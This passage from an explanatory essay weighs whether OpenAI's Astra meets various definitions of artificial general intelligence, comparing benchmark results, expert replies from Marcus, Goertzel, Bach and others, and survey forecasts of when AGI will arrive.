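| Match a well-educated adult in ten mental domains | Very high scores in maths | Scores for the other domains, especially memory storage | Not scored |
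| Match skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Scattered benchmark results | Comparisons with skilled adults | Not shown |
| Acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | It needed fewer actions than most people in small games | Tests of other skills | Yes for the games, otherwise unknown |
| Learn any job from what a recruit is given | It learned within a game | A trial in a real job | Not tested |

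The charter's definition requires a comparison with people at work, which the published scores don't provide. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra evidently fails at many of these tasks, but workers might fail at more or fewer. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, so even if Astra outperformed everyone at desk work, the verdict would depend on what share of valuable work is desk work.

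Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, leaves open whether the system meets the economic definitions until there is evidence of machines replacing workers. Widespread replacement would be strong evidence that it does, but the charter requires only that a system outperform people. An employer might keep human staff for legal reasons even if a machine did the work better.

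Hendrycks and colleagues measured AI systems against a well-educated adult, with 100% meaning AGI, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Nobody seems to have published a total for Astra, and its other results can't replace one. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of maths problems that almost any well-educated adult would fail, but maths contributes at most ten percentage points to the total.

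GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories. Astra could earn points there only through saved text, so an evaluator would have to decide whether that text is part of the system. If it isn't, Astra can't be an AGI by this definition, however well it does in the other nine domains.

"Levels of AGI" assigns systems a level rather than a total score. As Aguilera Briones recounts, Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging", the lowest level. The next level, "Competent", requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought this level was closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. ARC-AGI-3 compared Astra with members of the public playing games, so its results are little evidence of how Astra compares with trained accountants or translators.

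The best evidence about this standard is an informal judgement of a newer model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an entrepreneurship professor defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the definition. It wrote a research paper that he rated above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, though no human had fully checked the results. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

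The consultancy Forrester reached a more positive verdict on Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages of AGI, the first of which is also called "competent". At this stage, a system works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. It can recognise gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. A system that works in only one domain would be narrow by most definitions in use since the 1990s. "Competent AGI" has arrived by Forrester's standard, but nobody has shown that any system meets DeepMind's standard for it.

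Astra has the strongest case on efficient learning, because it needed so few actions on ARC-AGI-3. The designers set the human baseline by testing about 500 people, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" in capability but did not claim it was an AGI. That caution follows from the foundation's definition. If an AGI must be able to acquire any skill a human can, failing to learn simple games would count heavily against a system, but learning them would demonstrate only one kind of skill.

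No published trial has put Astra in a job with the handbook, colleagues and corrections a new employee would get. Some of the professor's experiments with Fable 5.2 come closer to this than a benchmark does. In one, he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. It learned to do this from the apps' code, though it surely already knew a great deal about similar devices.

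In another experiment, Fable 5.2 recreated a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but didn't notice any by itself. A new employee might need the same corrections, but her employer would want to know whether she remembered them on the next project. The experiment didn't test whether the model would.

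The professor also asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming public projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments. He would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, so the result is evidence that the model can plan a business, but not that it can learn to run one.

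### Replies to the claim

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, initially called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was pleased that it appeared to build symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. In one game, for example, Astra kept notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a private shorthand for moving parts of a mechanism. Marcus wanted to know how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where software can check the answer.

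Marcus was much harsher about Huang. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him saying that Huang's post felt like "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus's own standard comes from a 2024 bet with Miles Brundage. They agreed on ten very different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. By 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

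The ten tasks are more exact than anything Brockman or Huang offered, and Marcus committed himself to them long before Astra existed. But they test performance, so neither failing most of them nor passing eight would show how efficiently Astra learns.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lets him get more done but lacks a creative spark. He also remarked that it only does things he could do himself. Hassabis's definition and Nilsson's employment test require roughly that, only faster than a skilled person. The remark therefore counts against Astra only if an AGI has to surpass people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The lack of creativity is a stronger objection, since people can be creative, but he offered no test of it.

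Joscha Bach's objection is about efficiency. He holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading, and he also objects to the computing power that models use for even the simplest query. No human could meet his standard for learning, so it can't define human-level generality. It is closer to Sutskever's idea of a superhuman learner, with the learner's experience counted from the start of pretraining.

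Such high standards may exist because, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas's own standard is much lower. He says "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning that AGI arrived with the first large language models, years before Astra.

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared early language models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. They expected people to look back on these models as the first AGI, just as people now regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though its successors far surpassed it. Marcus disputed this in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. The analogy shows that a system can be general and still work badly, but it doesn't show that language models are general. ENIAC counts as general-purpose because its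 operators could set it up to carry out a very wide range of calculations exactly, whereas a language model may attempt any task but get it wrong.

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues repeated the claim that AGI had arrived in an essay in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. They say that this flexibility has historically been central to the idea of AGI. The 2007 book that popularised the term only partly supports them, because it described AGI in terms of performance as well as learning.

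Elon Musk made a bolder claim in November, after Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Musk was impressed by what a system had done, while LeCun was asking what a system could learn and how much practice it needed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports one reader's objection that the 17-year-old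 had had 17 years of training, which raises the familiar problem of when to start counting experience.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

A dispute is merely verbal if it disappears when both sides describe the facts without the disputed word, and much of this one does. Agüera y Arcas can agree that language models need far more text than a person reads, and Bach can agree that the models attempt a huge range of tasks. A similar dispute followed a research team's claim in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early leading model. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

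Some disagreements don't depend on how AGI is defined. Marcus predicts that Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks, and testers could check this without using the term. Whether a model that learns games quickly can also learn an office job is a factual question too.

Aguilera Briones offers a more systematic explanation of why verdicts differ. He sorts definitions by what each one counts as an achievement:

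- performance on tasks
- replacing human labour
- a place on a scale of capabilities
- a profile of mental abilities
- efficiency in acquiring skills

One writer refuses to choose a unit and considers the term AGI unsuitable for a yes-or-no verdict. He argues that the Levels of AGI, the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's measure are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity. If he is right, better evidence about Astra would make each verdict more certain but wouldn't make the verdicts agree.

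To demonstrate this, he took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against each kind of definition. Only the performance definitions supported it. The definitions based on a scale of capabilities, a profile of mental abilities or skill-acquisition efficiency did not, and the economic definitions left the question open. He thinks the claim is persuasive because it combines an easy requirement, "many" tasks, with one that sounds demanding, outperforming a well-educated adult.

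He used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results don't apply directly to Astra. The skill-acquisition verdict relied on low 2025 scores on ARC-AGI-2, which no longer challenges the strongest models. He also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and says others still need to repeat the exercise.

His explanation fits some disagreements better than others. Forrester and DeepMind both describe what a system can do, but one sets a much lower threshold for "competent", so their disagreement is more about where to set the threshold than about what to measure. Separate quantities can also rise together, which may make them harder to tell apart in the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol was strong at mathematics but weak on ARC-AGI-3, whereas Astra did well at both.

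The opposing view is that one of these quantities matters more than the others. ARC Prize and Goldfeder and colleagues both favour learning, though only ARC Prize calls its goal AGI. The main argument for favouring learning is that performance comes from it. A list of what Astra could do in September 2026 will be out of date after the next update or change in the economy, while a good measure of how it learns would also help predict how it handles work that doesn't exist yet. People planning for the long term have good reason to prefer such a measure.

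A translator who is about to lose her job to a machine has less reason to define general intelligence by the ability to learn, since how the machine learned makes no difference to her. The argument for that definition also assumes that a measure of learning predicts how systems will handle new work, and there is little evidence that ARC-AGI scores do.

What people value in intelligence also changes, as do definitions of AGI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova points out that before encyclopedias and the internet, people considered knowing many facts a hallmark of intelligence. They now put more weight on fluid intelligence. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including fixing a car, but most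 of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. These definitions lowered the bar by leaving out what machines were bad at, though critics often accuse sceptics of raising it whenever machines improve.

Aguilera Briones wants institutions to examine who chooses the definition, because the choice affects company valuations, regulation and contracts. His audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, and who may change the threshold. Brockman's announcement would do badly on this audit because the company that built Astra also wrote the definition and declared that Astra had met it. The claim could still be true, but these overlapping roles are a reason to want someone else to check it.

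### Forecasts of different things

Definitions also affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "weakly general AI", while the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a much stricter standard. The forecast dates are decades apart. But the two groups of forecasters are different, so some of the gap may come from their beliefs about AI rather than from the definitions.

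A cleaner comparison comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, because both forecasts are from the same survey of researchers. Aguilera Briones quotes its results:

| Milestone | Year by which researchers gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Both questions concerned what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The date for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but the researchers' answers put it 69 years later. They may have pictured separate tasks in one case and whole occupations, including the judgement and coordination they involve, in the other. A journalist could have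 reported either date as the year when experts expect machines to match people.
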